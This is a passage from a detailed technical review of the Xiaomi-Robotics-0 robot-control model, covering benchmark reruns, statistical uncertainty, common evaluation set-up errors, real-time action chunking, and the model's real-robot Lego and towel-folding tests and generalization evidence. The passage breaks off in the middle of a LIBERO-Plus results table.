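Ai2's *vla-evaluation-harness*, the tool's documentation, describes this as six models "reproduced within 2pp of published scores". That overstates the agreement, because three of the eleven results missed by more than 2 percentage points. However, the size of a miss is a poor guide to how serious it is. DB-CogACT's 6.0-point miss on SimplerEnv is less than one standard error if both tests had 96 episodes, the usual number for WidowX. GR00T's 2.1-point miss on LIBERO is more than three standard errors, but the weights may explain it, since Ai2 had to use a checkpoint from the user community. (Ai2 refers readers to separate notes for GR00T's 8.0-point drop.) X-VLA's 1.0-point miss on WidowX is a single episode, 91 successes instead of 92, while its drop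 of only 0.13 on CALVIN is about two standard errors.

Ten of the eleven reruns scored below the published result. If a rerun were equally likely to score above or below, this would happen less than 1% of the time, although the results aren't fully independent because some share a codebase. The pattern could arise because laboratories publish their best checkpoint, or because the reruns contain small set-up mistakes. Either way, a rerun of Xiaomi's model will probably score slightly below its published result.

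Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was not among the six, and Ai2's documentation from mid-2026 doesn't list it as a supported model, so a user would have to write the connecting code. Ai2 also runs a leaderboard, which by May 2026 covered 1,885 models on 18 benchmarks. The leaderboard has included Xiaomi's SimplerEnv results since March, but Ai2 collects the scores from papers and doesn't check them. Tables in other papers often reuse published scores in the same way. *MiniWAM* (2026), for example, lists Xiaomi-Robotics-0 at 98.7% on LIBERO and credits the number to Xiaomi's own paper, so the same score in several papers may come from a single measurement.

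### Mistakes that leave the robot moving

In the worst failure Choi and colleagues describe, a wrong robot-state input cut X-VLA's LIBERO score from 97.8% to 42%. The arm still moved and often succeeded, so someone who didn't know the published score would have concluded that X-VLA was a mediocre model.

Robot state is easy to get wrong because it can be written in several ways. A program can measure the gripper's position from the robot's base or from a fixed point in the room, and it can express a rotation as three angles, as an axis and an angle, or as six numbers. Ai2's fixes for X-VLA included converting both the reference point and the rotation format. Xiaomi's diffusion transformer also receives the robot's state, so the same mistakes are possible there. The images must also come from the same cameras as in post-training, in the same order and at the same size. Ai2 had to fix how its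 software resized SimplerEnv images for DB-CogACT.

Actions can be absolute (a position for the gripper to reach) or relative (a distance to move from its current position). Which type to use depends on the model, not the benchmark. According to LoongForge's *SimplerEnv WidowX Evaluation*, a guide to running these tests, X-VLA needs absolute control on the four WidowX tasks, while GR00T N1.6 needs relative control. If a simulator interprets "30 centimetres in front of the base" as "move 30 centimetres forward", the arm will overshoot almost every target.

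Scale is less obvious. Many models output numbers between −1 and 1, and a program converts them into real movements using the range found in the training data:

$$a = a_{\text{low}} + \frac{x+1}{2}\,(a_{\text{high}} - a_{\text{low}})$$

Here $x$ is the model's output and $a$ is the movement. Some codebases set $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ to the smallest and largest recorded movements, and others use the 1st and 99th percentiles to exclude outliers. Suppose the extremes are ±10 centimetres and the percentiles are ±4 centimetres. An output of 0.5 then means a movement of 5 centimetres if the codebase uses the extremes, but 2 centimetres if it uses the percentiles. Ai2 had to make this setting adjustable for models built with the StarVLA toolkit.

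The robot can also execute only part of a chunk, performing the first $T_e$ of the $T$ predicted actions before the model predicts again. The benchmark descriptions in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* give $T$ but not $T_e$, so a user needs to get $T_e$ from Xiaomi's inference code. On CALVIN, where a task may last 360 steps, executing all 10 actions means at most 36 predictions per task, and executing 5 means at most 72. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied the number of actions executed between predictions for several models and found that it changed their success rates.

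Random seeds matter less, because a different seed gives a different but equally valid run as long as the starting scenes and the number of episodes stay the same. But a rerun needs a rule for counting crashed episodes. Ai2's tool leaves them out of the success rate. If 20 of LIBERO's 2,000 episodes crashed, counting them as failures instead would lower the success rate by about one percentage point.

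### How close a rerun should come

The table shows how far a rerun with a perfect set-up could differ from the published score by chance, in points for success rates and in tasks for CALVIN. The third column assumes a rerun long enough to have almost no chance error, so the range is 1.96 standard errors of the published score. The last column assumes a rerun as long as Xiaomi's, which would have the same chance error as the original and widen the range by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

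| Test | Published score | 95% range, very long rerun | 95% range, rerun of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 98.7% | ±0.5 | ±0.7 |
| CALVIN ABC→D | 4.75 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 |
| CALVIN ABCD→D | 4.80 | ±0.05 | ±0.06 |
| Google Robot, Visual Matching | 85.5% | ±3 | ±4 |
| WidowX | 79.2% | ±8 | ±11 |

A result inside the narrower range is a match. A result outside the narrower range but inside the wider one could still be due to chance if the rerun was no longer than the original. A result outside both ranges is a reason to check for mistakes.

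Reruns by experienced groups also fall outside the LIBERO range. The published score for π0.5 is 96.9%. Choi and colleagues got 97.7% and *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) reports 96.2%, each from 2,000 episodes. Those two results are 2.8 standard errors apart, so the gap probably reflects some difference in set-up as well as chance. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, reports 97.5% for its own fine-tuned π0.5, but from a command that runs only 10 episodes per task, or 400 in total. The standard error is then 0.8 points, and the result would be compatible with any of the others.

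### Xiaomi's LIBERO checkpoint, run again

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran the released checkpoints of six models through LIBERO three times each, with a different seed each time, for a total of 6,000 episodes per model. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest average, 98.1%.

| Suite | Published | Rerun | Failures per 500 episodes, published | Failures per 500 episodes, rerun |
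|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.8% | 98.67% | 6 | 6.7 |
| Object | 100.0% | 100.00% | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | 98.8% | 97.93% | 6 | 10.3 |
| Long | 97.2% | 95.80% | 14 | 21 |

The average is 0.6 points below Xiaomi's, just outside the narrower range. With 6,000 episodes the rerun's standard error is 0.18 points, and the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.18^2} = 0.31$$

so the gap is about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce one that large about one time in twenty. The three runs also varied somewhat more than the formula predicts, which weakens the case for a real difference a little further.

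Wang and colleagues mark the result "pending verification". They rank only models whose runs they classify as faithful to the official procedure, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 isn't yet one of them. A small mismatch in the set-up could therefore account for part of the gap, as could a lucky run at Xiaomi. The rerun rules out any serious problem with the released weights and supports a true success rate of about 98%. It also makes the lead over EO-1 look even less secure, although comparing Xiaomi-Robotics-0's rerun with EO-1's published 98.2% would be unfair, since reruns tend to score lower.

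The CALVIN rerun score of 4.73 is well within the range. None of these groups reran ABCD→D or SimplerEnv, so Xiaomi's least certain score, the 79.2% on WidowX, is still based on one test of 96 episodes.

### Telling a set-up error from bad luck

LIBERO's Object suite is a good place to start. Xiaomi's model had no failures there in 500 episodes, and Wang and colleagues saw none in 1,500. A true failure rate above 0.15% would make 2,000 successes in a row unlikely. Even at 0.15%, the chance of two or more failures in 50 episodes is less than 0.3%. Two failures in the first 50 episodes are therefore strong evidence of a mistake, and a user can stop the test to look for it. A run without failures is weaker evidence that the setup is correct, because a slightly wrong setting may only cause failures on the longer tasks.

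Another quick check is to replay a recorded LIBERO demonstration through the same control code, which tests the action format without the model. If the recorded movements no longer complete the task, the fault is in the conversion or the simulator. If they do, the next things to check are the model's inputs and the scaling of its outputs. It also helps to run π0.5 or X-VLA in the same installation and compare the results with published reruns, which are available from several groups for π0.5 and from Ai2 for X-VLA on all three benchmarks.

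When the gap is small, the only real way to tell luck from a set-up error is to run more episodes, because the effect of luck shrinks as the test grows while a set-up error stays the same size. Ai2 cut the time for 2,000 LIBERO episodes from about 14 hours to 18 minutes by running 50 copies of the simulator at once on one H100, a data-centre graphics card. That test used a different model, DB-CogACT; Xiaomi's needed about 11 gigabytes of graphics memory in Wang and colleagues' tests. On WidowX, extra episodes help only up to a point. Running ten times as many would measure the checkpoint's success rate to within about 2.6 points, but Xiaomi's published figure would still be uncertain by 8 points.

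A rerun can miss the published score even with the right settings, because the released weights may not be the ones that produced it. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, six of seven public LIBERO checkpoints came within 1.9 points of their published scores. The seventh, SmolVLA, got 76.35% instead of 87.3%, because its developers had trained the released version on one eighth as many samples as the version behind the published score.

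### Repeating the training as well

Until April 2026, outsiders could test Xiaomi's checkpoints but couldn't repeat the training that produced them from the pre-trained model. Xiaomi has since released the full post-training pipeline on GitHub, according to its project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. Other labs can now train their own LIBERO checkpoints and check how much of the 98.7% depends on one lucky training run.

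The ranges above are too narrow for that kind of rerun. *GenPA* (2026), which describes a different robot model, reports LIBERO scores for seven checkpoints from each of nine training runs. The 63 scores range from 97.0% to 99.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. Chance alone would give about 0.30 over 2,000 test episodes, so the checkpoints do differ. In one run, the score fell from 98.5% to 97.1% in 2,000 training steps, then returned to 98.6% after another 4,000. Someone who retrains Xiaomi's model and gets 97.8% has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

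Post-training also lets researchers try the model on benchmarks for which Xiaomi released no checkpoint, such as RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. *MiniWAM* cites a score of 40.5% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 from the benchmark's official leaderboard, in a category where models train only on demonstrations in tidy scenes. It also cites scores of 33.8% and 24.8% for two other models in that category. Xiaomi's paper doesn't include this test, but the scores are low enough that a better model could score much higher, unlike on LIBERO.

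## The real-robot tests: taking apart Lego and folding towels

Xiaomi released no weights for its real-robot tasks, so other laboratories can't rerun those tests as they can the simulations. Xiaomi's robot folded 1.2 towels a minute with Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and about 1 a minute with each of three other systems.

The tests compared Xiaomi-Robotics-0 with π0.5 and two other versions of Xiaomi's own model. Xiaomi's versions differ in how they handle the 80 milliseconds the model needs for each prediction.

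### What 80 milliseconds costs

The robot performs 30 actions a second, and each prediction takes the same time as 2.4 actions. In synchronous execution, the robot performs the first $T_e$ actions of a 30-action chunk, then stands still while the model computes the next chunk from the latest camera images.

The time lost to these pauses depends on $T_e$, which *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* doesn't give for the real robot. With a smaller $T_e$, the model uses fresh images more often, but the robot also stops more often. The last column of the table shows how much faster the robot would work if it made the same movements without stopping.

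| Actions between predictions ($T_e$) | Time moving | Time waiting | Share of time spent waiting | Gain from removing the pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 333 ms | 80 ms | 19% | 24% |
| 15 | 500 ms | 80 ms | 14% | 16% |
| 20 | 667 ms | 80 ms | 11% | 12% |
| 30 | 1,000 ms | 80 ms | 7% | 8% |

At $T_e$ = 12 the gain would be 20%, equal to Xiaomi's lead in towel folding. Pauses this long can therefore matter, even though a single one is barely visible.

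### Moving while the model computes

In asynchronous execution, the robot keeps performing actions from the old chunk while the model computes the next one. The simplest version switches to the new chunk as soon as it arrives. Because the model starts each chunk from fresh noise, the old chunk may move the arm toward the left corner of a towel and the new one toward the right corner. The arm then jerks at the switch, which can take it into a situation unlike anything in the training recordings.

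*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) proposed real-time chunking (RTC) to prevent this. The robot will keep performing actions from the old chunk while the model computes the new one. RTC fixes those actions as the start of the new chunk, called the prefix, and the model fills in the rest to fit them.

The original method does this with an already trained model by steering each denoising step towards the known actions. The steering takes extra computation, which lengthens the delay that RTC is meant to hide. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model to condition on the known actions. Xiaomi built on this version, called training-time RTC.

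During training, the program pretends that a prediction will take $d$ time steps, with $d$ drawn at random. It gives the model the first $d$ actions of the recorded chunk without any noise and sets their flow-matching time $\tau$ to 1, the value for a finished action. The remaining actions get noise as usual. The loss covers only those remaining actions, since the model already has the right answer for the others:

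$$L = \sum_{i=d}^{T-1} \lVert v_i - (a_i - \epsilon_i) \rVert^2$$

As in ordinary flow matching, $v_i$ is the network's velocity for action $i$ and $a_i - \epsilon_i$ is the correct one.

Suppose Xiaomi's robot performs 10 actions between predictions and uses a prefix of three actions. The first chunk covers steps 0 to 29. At step 10, the model receives new images and starts computing a second chunk, for steps 10 to 39. The first three actions of this chunk are fixed copies of actions 10, 11 and 12 from the old one, and the robot performs them while the model computes the rest. The new chunk is ready after 2.4 steps, and the robot switches to it at step 13. The robot never has to stop, and the new movement continues from the old one.

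The prefix must be at least as long as the delay, or the robot would reach actions that the model had chosen without knowing which actions came before them. Xiaomi trained with prefixes of 0 to 6 actions, and 6 actions last 200 milliseconds. A long prefix leaves a margin for slow predictions but delays the robot's response to new images. With a prefix of 6, new images can't affect the robot's actions until 200 milliseconds after the cameras took them.

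Black and colleagues tested training-time RTC in simulation, with 2,048 episodes per setting. It did better than the original RTC at delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse at shorter delays. They also tested both versions on real robots, which used π0.6, a successor to π0.5, to build a cardboard box and make espresso. The average delay was 108 milliseconds with training-time RTC and 135 with the original. Both versions were faster than synchronous execution, and their success rates were similar.

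### A shortcut in the prefix

Cai and colleagues found a flaw in training-time RTC. A person steering a robot rarely changes direction within a thirtieth of a second, so each recorded action resembles the one before it. A model that receives the last few actions can therefore predict the next ones fairly well by continuing them, without using the camera images.

Suppose the prefix shows the hand moving 1 centimetre per step. Copying that motion for the next five steps gives a perfect prediction if the recorded hand keeps moving at the same speed, but is wrong by 1 centimetre at every step if the hand stops to grip a brick. Recordings contain many more smooth stretches than stops, so copying gives a low average loss. But it works badly on a real robot, because success depends on the stops and turns.

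Cai and colleagues made three changes to discourage copying. A transformer processes each action as a token, a bundle of numbers with a position index that gives its place in the sequence. The simplest change adds 10 to the index of every noisy action. After a prefix at positions 0, 1 and 2, the first noisy action has position 13 instead of 3. This gap helps the network distinguish the actions it is given from those it has to work out.

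The second change is to the attention mask, which specifies which other tokens each token can take in information from. Xiaomi's diffusion transformer originally had a causal mask, which let each action use every earlier action in the chunk, including the whole prefix. The new mask limits each action to using those from the previous $w$ time steps. The table shows the effect for a prefix of actions 0 to 2, with $w$ set to 3 as an example.

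| Noisy action | Earlier actions it can use, causal mask | Earlier actions it can use, new mask |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 |

Action 3 can still use the whole prefix, which keeps the join smooth, but action 6 can't use any of it directly. Every action can use the images, the instruction and the robot's state. In a grid showing which tokens each token can use, the permitted cells form a vertical strip and a diagonal band, so the design is called a Λ-shaped mask, after the Greek capital lambda.

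The mask makes copying the prefix harder to learn but not impossible, because information can still pass from action to action through the diffusion transformer's 16 layers. For example, action 5 uses action 2 in one layer, and action 6 uses action 5 in the next. With $w$ = 3, the prefix could influence even the last of the 30 actions after nine layers. Cai and colleagues' claim that the mask forces later actions to rely on other signals, such as the images, is therefore a little too strong.

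The third change reweights the loss. Whenever training uses a prefix, the program adds up the absolute differences between the model's current prediction and the recording, and gives more weight to samples with a large total. In the example above, the moment when the hand stops to grip a brick would get more weight than the smooth stretch. A squared loss already penalizes large errors more than small ones, and the reweighting strengthens that effect.

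Xiaomi's project page, also called *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, lists another technique that the paper leaves out. It randomly hides some of the prefix actions during training but always keeps the last few visible. The page doesn't mention the paper's position offset. Only the three techniques in the paper can be tied to the test results with any confidence.

### Four systems on one robot

The test robot has two arms with six joints each. It has a camera on each wrist for close-up views and a third camera that covers the whole scene. Xiaomi ran four systems on it:

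- π0.5 started from the base model that Physical Intelligence released. Xiaomi post-trained it for each task with the official fine-tuning code and ran it synchronously.
- Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (Sync) is Xiaomi's model with ordinary post-training and synchronous execution.
- Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (Training RTC) runs asynchronously, using Black and colleagues' method without Xiaomi's remedies.
- Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the full version, runs asynchronously with the remedies.

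This design is better than only comparing the full model with a competitor, because each comparison tests something different. Comparing π0.5 with the Sync version tests two models under the same kind of execution. Comparing the Training RTC version with the full version tests the remedies while keeping the pre-trained model the same.

### Lego: more speed, a few lost bricks

In the Lego task, the robot has to pull a structure apart and put each brick in the bin for its colour. It needs both arms, one to hold the structure and the other to pull. The bricks also resist until they suddenly come loose.

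Xiaomi used structures of 5, 10 and 20 bricks. It ran nine trials per size, three on each of three different structures. A fourth setting had 34 bricks on the table, some single and some joined in twos and threes, and Xiaomi ran it three times. The success rate is the share of bricks that end up in the right bin. Throughput is the number of correctly sorted bricks divided by the total time.

Cai and colleagues describe the success rates of all four systems as comparable, with the two synchronous systems slightly ahead. The next table shows how large a difference in success rate would have to be to be meaningful. It assumes a success rate of 90%, an illustrative figure rather than Xiaomi's result.

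| Setting | Trials per system | Bricks per system | Standard error, one system | Standard error, gap between two systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-brick structures | 9 | 45 | 4.5 points | 6.3 points |
| 10-brick structures | 9 | 90 | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |
| 20-brick structures | 9 | 180 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 34 bricks | 3 | 102 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |

A slight lead for the synchronous systems could easily be chance. In the smallest setting, one brick changes the success rate by more than 2 points. Over all 417 bricks, the standard error of the difference between two systems would be about 2 points. That estimate is too low, because bricks in the same trial aren't independent, and a gripper with a bad hold on a structure may lose several at once.

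A plausible reason for it, however, is that the asynchronous systems react less quickly and grasp less precisely, as Cai and colleagues report. Tension then builds up between a brick and the gripper's fingers, and the brick can shoot out of the robot's reach. A synchronous robot is standing still when it takes its images, so the new chunk starts from exactly the position they show. An asynchronous robot keeps moving for another 80 milliseconds. At 10 centimetres a second, it covers 8 millimetres in that time, the distance between neighbouring studs on a Lego brick. The model can allow for the movement given in the prefix, but it can't yet respond to a brick that has slipped since the robot took its images.

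The full version had higher Lego throughput than the Training RTC version, the Sync version and π0.5. The Sync version also beat π0.5. A faster system can have higher throughput even if it misses more bricks, so which system is better depends on how much missed bricks matter. For example, a system that sorts 19 of 20 bricks in 4 minutes has a throughput of 4.75 bricks a minute, while one that sorts 18 in 3 minutes and 20 seconds has a throughput of 5.4 but misses twice as many bricks.

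The throughput figure also depends on when timing stops. If a system keeps searching the table for one lost brick, the extra time lowers its throughput. Xiaomi states a time limit for towels but none for Lego, and it doesn't say how a Lego trial ends.

### Towels: two half-hours each

In the towel task, the robot takes a towel from a tray, flattens it, folds it in half twice and puts it aside. Flattening is the hard part because a crumpled towel's corners are often hidden and its shape varies each time.

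Each system attempted to fold towels in two continuous half-hour sessions, with a set of six different towels. An attempt that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. Throughput is the number of towels folded successfully divided by the session length. The table shows the results alongside those for Lego.

| System | Execution | Lego success rate | Lego throughput | Towels per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
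| π0.5 | Synchronous | Slightly higher | Below the Sync version | About 1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (Sync) | Synchronous | Slightly higher | Above π0.5 | About 1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (Training RTC) | Asynchronous | Slightly lower | Below the full version | About 1 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Asynchronous | Slightly lower | Highest | 1.2 |

The Training RTC version often got stuck. The robot flattens a towel by flinging it open in the air. This fails if the grippers have accidentally picked up several layers, and the robot then needs to let go and grasp the towel again. The Training RTC version repeated the fling instead. Cai and colleagues take this as a sign that it was copying its prefix and neglecting the images. They report that the full version avoids such loops.

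The loops fit that explanation but don't prove it. The prefix covers at most a fifth of a second, so copying could keep the arm moving through a fling, but it doesn't obviously explain why the robot starts another. A model that uses only the current images also has no record of how many times it has tried. It may fling again because a fling usually followed a bunched-up towel in the recordings. A more direct test, which wouldn't require any towels, would keep the prefix fixed, change the camera images, and measure how much the later actions change. If the Training RTC version's actions hardly changed while the full version's did, that would show that the Training RTC version was copying the prefix.

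Xiaomi's project page has clips of the full version recovering from problems. The robot flings a towel with one hand to expose a hidden corner. When it has pulled two towels from the tray, it puts one back before folding. On the Lego task, it tries a different grasp after one fails. The clips show that the robot can recover in these ways, but Xiaomi chose which clips to show, so we can't judge from them how often the recoveries work.

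### 72 towels against 60

At 1.2 towels a minute, the total after an hour is 72, compared with 60 at 1 a minute. Both rates are rounded, so the true gap could be from 6 to 18 towels.

The extra towels may have come from quicker folding or from fewer failures, and we can't tell which from throughput alone. If the full version never failed, it averaged 50 seconds per towel. Another system could fold at the same speed but finish only 60 towels in the hour if five of its attempts ran to the two-minute limit, because those attempts would take up ten minutes. That may be roughly what happened to the Training RTC version, since it often got stuck. Xiaomi doesn't report a success rate for towel folding, which would have shown whether failures explain the difference.

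The Training RTC version had no pauses, yet it folded no more towels than the Sync version, so removing the pauses was not enough by itself to raise the towel score. The full version's lead comes either from avoiding the loops or from avoiding the loops and removing the pauses together.

How much of the lead could be luck? The formula for success rates doesn't apply to a count of towels per hour, but there is a similar one. Let $N$ be the number of towels folded, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the time between successful folds divided by its mean. The standard error of $N$ is then roughly $c\sqrt{N}$, and for the gap between the two systems it is

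$$\mathrm{SE} \approx c\,\sqrt{72 + 60} = 11.5\,c$$

If the robot folds at a steady pace, $c$ is small and 12 towels is a large gap. If it alternates between quick folds and much longer ones, $c$ is large. The lead is about 2.1 standard errors at $c$ = 0.5, but only about one at $c$ = 1. Five two-minute failures scattered among 60 folds would raise $c$ to about 0.6 for that system, even if every successful fold took the same time.

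At a guess, the lead is around two standard errors. That makes the towel result fairly good evidence that the full version is better, but much weaker evidence than the CALVIN result, where the lead over FLOWER was about six standard errors.

Xiaomi could have made the result easier to judge by printing the count for each session. Sessions of 35 and 37 towels against 29 and 31 would be convincing, while sessions of 28 and 44 against 24 and 36 would show very little, even though the totals are the same. Black and colleagues put error bars on their real-robot success rates and times. The robot study *A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* goes further, marking which systems differ at a 95% confidence level, and the dataset published with it, *Data from*, contains the counts behind its figures.

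Error bars would still not account for differences in lighting, gripper wear or operator between sessions, which could favour one system over another. Researchers usually guard against this by alternating the systems in random order. Cai and colleagues don't describe the order of their sessions.

### Was the comparison fair to π0.5?

The comparison with π0.5 was fair in some respects. Xiaomi fine-tuned π0.5 with the official code, using the same training settings and number of updates as for its own model. Many robotics papers compare a new model with much weaker rivals.

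The main problem is that π0.5 ran synchronously, while the version of Xiaomi's model with the best results ran asynchronously. Xiaomi could have run π0.5 asynchronously too. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* describes the original RTC as working on any diffusion- or flow-based VLA model without retraining, and π0.5 is flow-based. Xiaomi could also have post-trained π0.5 with training-time RTC, as it did with its own model.

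π0.5 might not have caught up even with real-time chunking (RTC). Black and colleagues found that both kinds of RTC made π0.6 faster, and OpenDriveLab, a robotics research group, reports higher throughput on its own robot after adding smoothing and RTC to a synchronous system. But training-time RTC brought Xiaomi's own model no gain on towels. Testing π0.5 with RTC as a fifth system would have answered the question, and would have required another hour of towel folding and 30 more Lego trials.

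The fairest available comparison is between π0.5 and the Sync version, which performed about equally on towels. The full version's lead over π0.5 on this task is therefore not evidence that Xiaomi has the better pre-trained model. On Lego, the Sync version had higher throughput than π0.5 at a similar success rate. Xiaomi reports the delay for its own model but not for π0.5, so the difference could come from more efficient movements or from shorter pauses.

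The two models also differed in how much they trained on the Lego and towel recordings. Xiaomi's model went through them about six times in pre-training, while π0.5 first trained on them in post-training. Post-training used batches of 2,048 samples, and if these were drawn evenly from all the recordings, each model went through the Lego data about twice and the towel data about four times at that stage.

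Those extra passes may have mattered less than they seem to, since returns usually diminish with repetition. But they make the tie on towel folding more striking, because π0.5, with the same kind of execution, matched a model that had trained on the task more than twice as much.

Testing its own model gave Xiaomi a less visible advantage. The same training settings don't necessarily suit both models equally well, and Xiaomi's engineers had spent months learning what works for theirs. None of this implies bad faith, and Physical Intelligence would have had the same advantage if it had run the test.

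### Which remedy helped?

Comparing the full version with the Training RTC version avoids most of these problems, because both start from the same pre-trained model, train on the same recordings and run asynchronously. The full version did better on both tasks, so the remedies probably help when used together.

Xiaomi didn't test these changes one by one, so the position offset might do nothing, or the mask might account for the whole gain. The effect of the reweighted loss is the hardest to interpret, because giving more weight to difficult moments could improve almost any robot model, whether or not it has a prefix to copy. Xiaomi applied the reweighting only to samples with a prefix, so the Sync version never had it. The full version's lead over the Sync version therefore combines the effects of asynchronous execution and a different loss.

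Removing one remedy at a time would require three more systems, each with its own post-training, and random variation in training could obscure the effect of each remedy. An hour of towel folding per system would be far too little to measure these effects, since the gaps for all the remedies together are about two standard errors. If one remedy accounted for a third of the gain, or 4 towels an hour, detecting its effect at two standard errors would take about eight hours with each system at $c$ = 0.5. A simulated task with an artificial delay, like the one Black and colleagues used, would be an easier place to start.

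Other groups have since proposed different ways to join chunks. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) adds a middle region to each chunk, between the fixed prefix and the free actions at the end, where the old chunk influences the new one without fully determining it. In Xiaomi's mask, the influence of the prefix also weakens gradually along the chunk. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies*, argue that RTC is external to the model and can make it switch between different ways of doing a task. Their alternative, Legato, trains the model to continue its own movements.

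## How much generalization the tests show

A model generalizes when it performs well on something that was not in its training data. The Lego and towel tests give little evidence of this, because Xiaomi had recorded 738 hours of those two tasks for training. Other groups have since tested the released LIBERO checkpoint under altered conditions. It performed well under new lighting and with new backgrounds but failed most of the time when the camera moved. None of the published tests covered here puts Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in a new room or gives it a task for which it had no training data.

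### What Xiaomi claimed, and what it tested

The strong claims about generalization in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* concern simulation. Cai and colleagues describe CALVIN's ABC→D setting as a measure of out-of-distribution generalization and take the SimplerEnv scores as a sign of "robust visual generalization". They also credit pre-training with "broad and generalizable" abilities to generate movement. But all their robot-control scores come from models post-trained on the same robot or benchmark, so they did not measure what pre-training alone achieved.

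The paper's last sentence describes plans to use larger and more varied data to "continue to improve" the model's "robustness and generalization capabilities in real-world tasks." This wording is modest, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim about real-world generalization.

"Generalization" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The table lists which tests bear on each.

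| What is new | Xiaomi's own tests | Other tests of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions | Small changes in all three simulation benchmarks | LIBERO-Plus, layout |
| Looks of the scene | CALVIN ABC→D, Variant Aggregation | LIBERO-Plus, lighting and background |
| Camera view or the arm's starting pose | None | LIBERO-Plus |
| Objects | None that isolates them | RoboDojo, mixed with layout changes |
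| Wording of a known instruction | CALVIN | LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-Para |
| Rooms | None on a real robot | None |
| Tasks, after a little training | Earbud packing | Four tasks in the *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* paper |
| Tasks, with no training | None | None |

### Recoveries on familiar tasks

Xiaomi doesn't say whether the six test towels or the Lego structures also appear in its training recordings, so the real-robot trials can't count as tests with new objects. The best evidence of generalization from these trials is the robot's recoveries in clips on the *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* project page, such as regrasping a brick or putting back an extra towel.

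These clips show that the robot isn't replaying one fixed sequence, but the same mishaps probably happened to the people who steered the robot during data collection. At two minutes per towel, the 400 hours of towel recordings would cover 12,000 towels. If two towels came out of the tray together once in a hundred times, the recordings would contain about 120 examples of a person dealing with it.

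The Training RTC version learned from the same recordings and still got stuck flinging bunched-up towels, so examples alone don't guarantee a recovery. The clips do show that the full version uses its training data well. A better test of generalization would be a mishap that can't have been in the recordings, such as a sock among the towels.

### What the VLM still knows

A VLM's web knowledge can help a robot with unfamiliar objects and instructions only if the model retains that knowledge after robot training. Xiaomi therefore ran ten vision-language tests on its VLM after pre-training, on the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and on π0.5.

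| Test | Mainly about | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Original VLM | Difference | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Reasoning about robot scenes | 40.8 | 40.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| SEED | General image understanding | 78.6 | 78.8 | −0.2 | 21.5 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 88.5 | 89.7 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 78.7 | 81.6 | −2.9 | 14.4 |
| MMBench | General image understanding | 84.4 | 88.7 | −4.3 | 22.1 |
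| MME | Perception and reasoning | 81.8 | 87.1 | −5.3 | 0.0 |
| MMMU | University-level questions | 46.2 | 51.7 | −5.5 | 19.9 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 72.0 | 78.0 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| SciQA | School science | 79.4 | 92.7 | −13.3 | 28.0 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 59.2 | 76.8 | −17.6 | 0.5 |

The gain on ERQA is three more correct answers out of 400, and each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the two models are effectively tied on that test. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the vision-language samples they made from robot recordings. The original VLM is ahead on the other nine tests by an average of 6.3 points. The largest losses are on charts and school science, which rarely matter for controlling a robot arm. Scores for recognizing objects in pictures barely fell.

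The variant trained without vision-language data scored zero even on POPE, where guessing would get about half the yes-or-no questions right. This means the variant no longer produced any usable answers. It may still have recognized the objects, so its zeros don't measure how much visual knowledge it had left for controlling a robot.

A bigger problem with using these scores to judge the finished robot is that Xiaomi measured them before post-training, which changes the VLM's weights and uses only robot data. Training on robot data alone produced the zeros. Post-training is much shorter than pre-training, so the damage may be small, but Xiaomi reports no vision-language scores for any post-trained checkpoint.

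Even when a VLM retains its knowledge, the part of the model that moves the arm may not benefit from it. π0.5 scored zero on both ERQA and POPE in Xiaomi's tests, yet it did considerably better than Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on altered versions of LIBERO. High vision-language scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a robot handles changed conditions.

### A moved camera

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on LIBERO tasks with one aspect of the scene changed at a time. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes. In the 2025 preprint, overall success rates are 15.6% for OpenVLA and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 76.5% and 97.1% on ordinary LIBERO.

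The benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, each attempted once. According to *OFlow* (2026), the camera changes include moving the camera closer or farther away, moving it around the scene on a sphere, and turning it in place. The other changes affect the lighting, background, object layout, arm's starting pose, instruction wording and image noise.

Wang and colleagues, who reran Xiaomi's LIBERO checkpoint, also ran it three times on LIBERO-Plus. The table shows their success rates in per cent. The number of tasks for each change comes from *SimpleMemVLA* (2026).

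| Change | Tasks | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LIBERO) | 40 | 98.1 | 96.5 |
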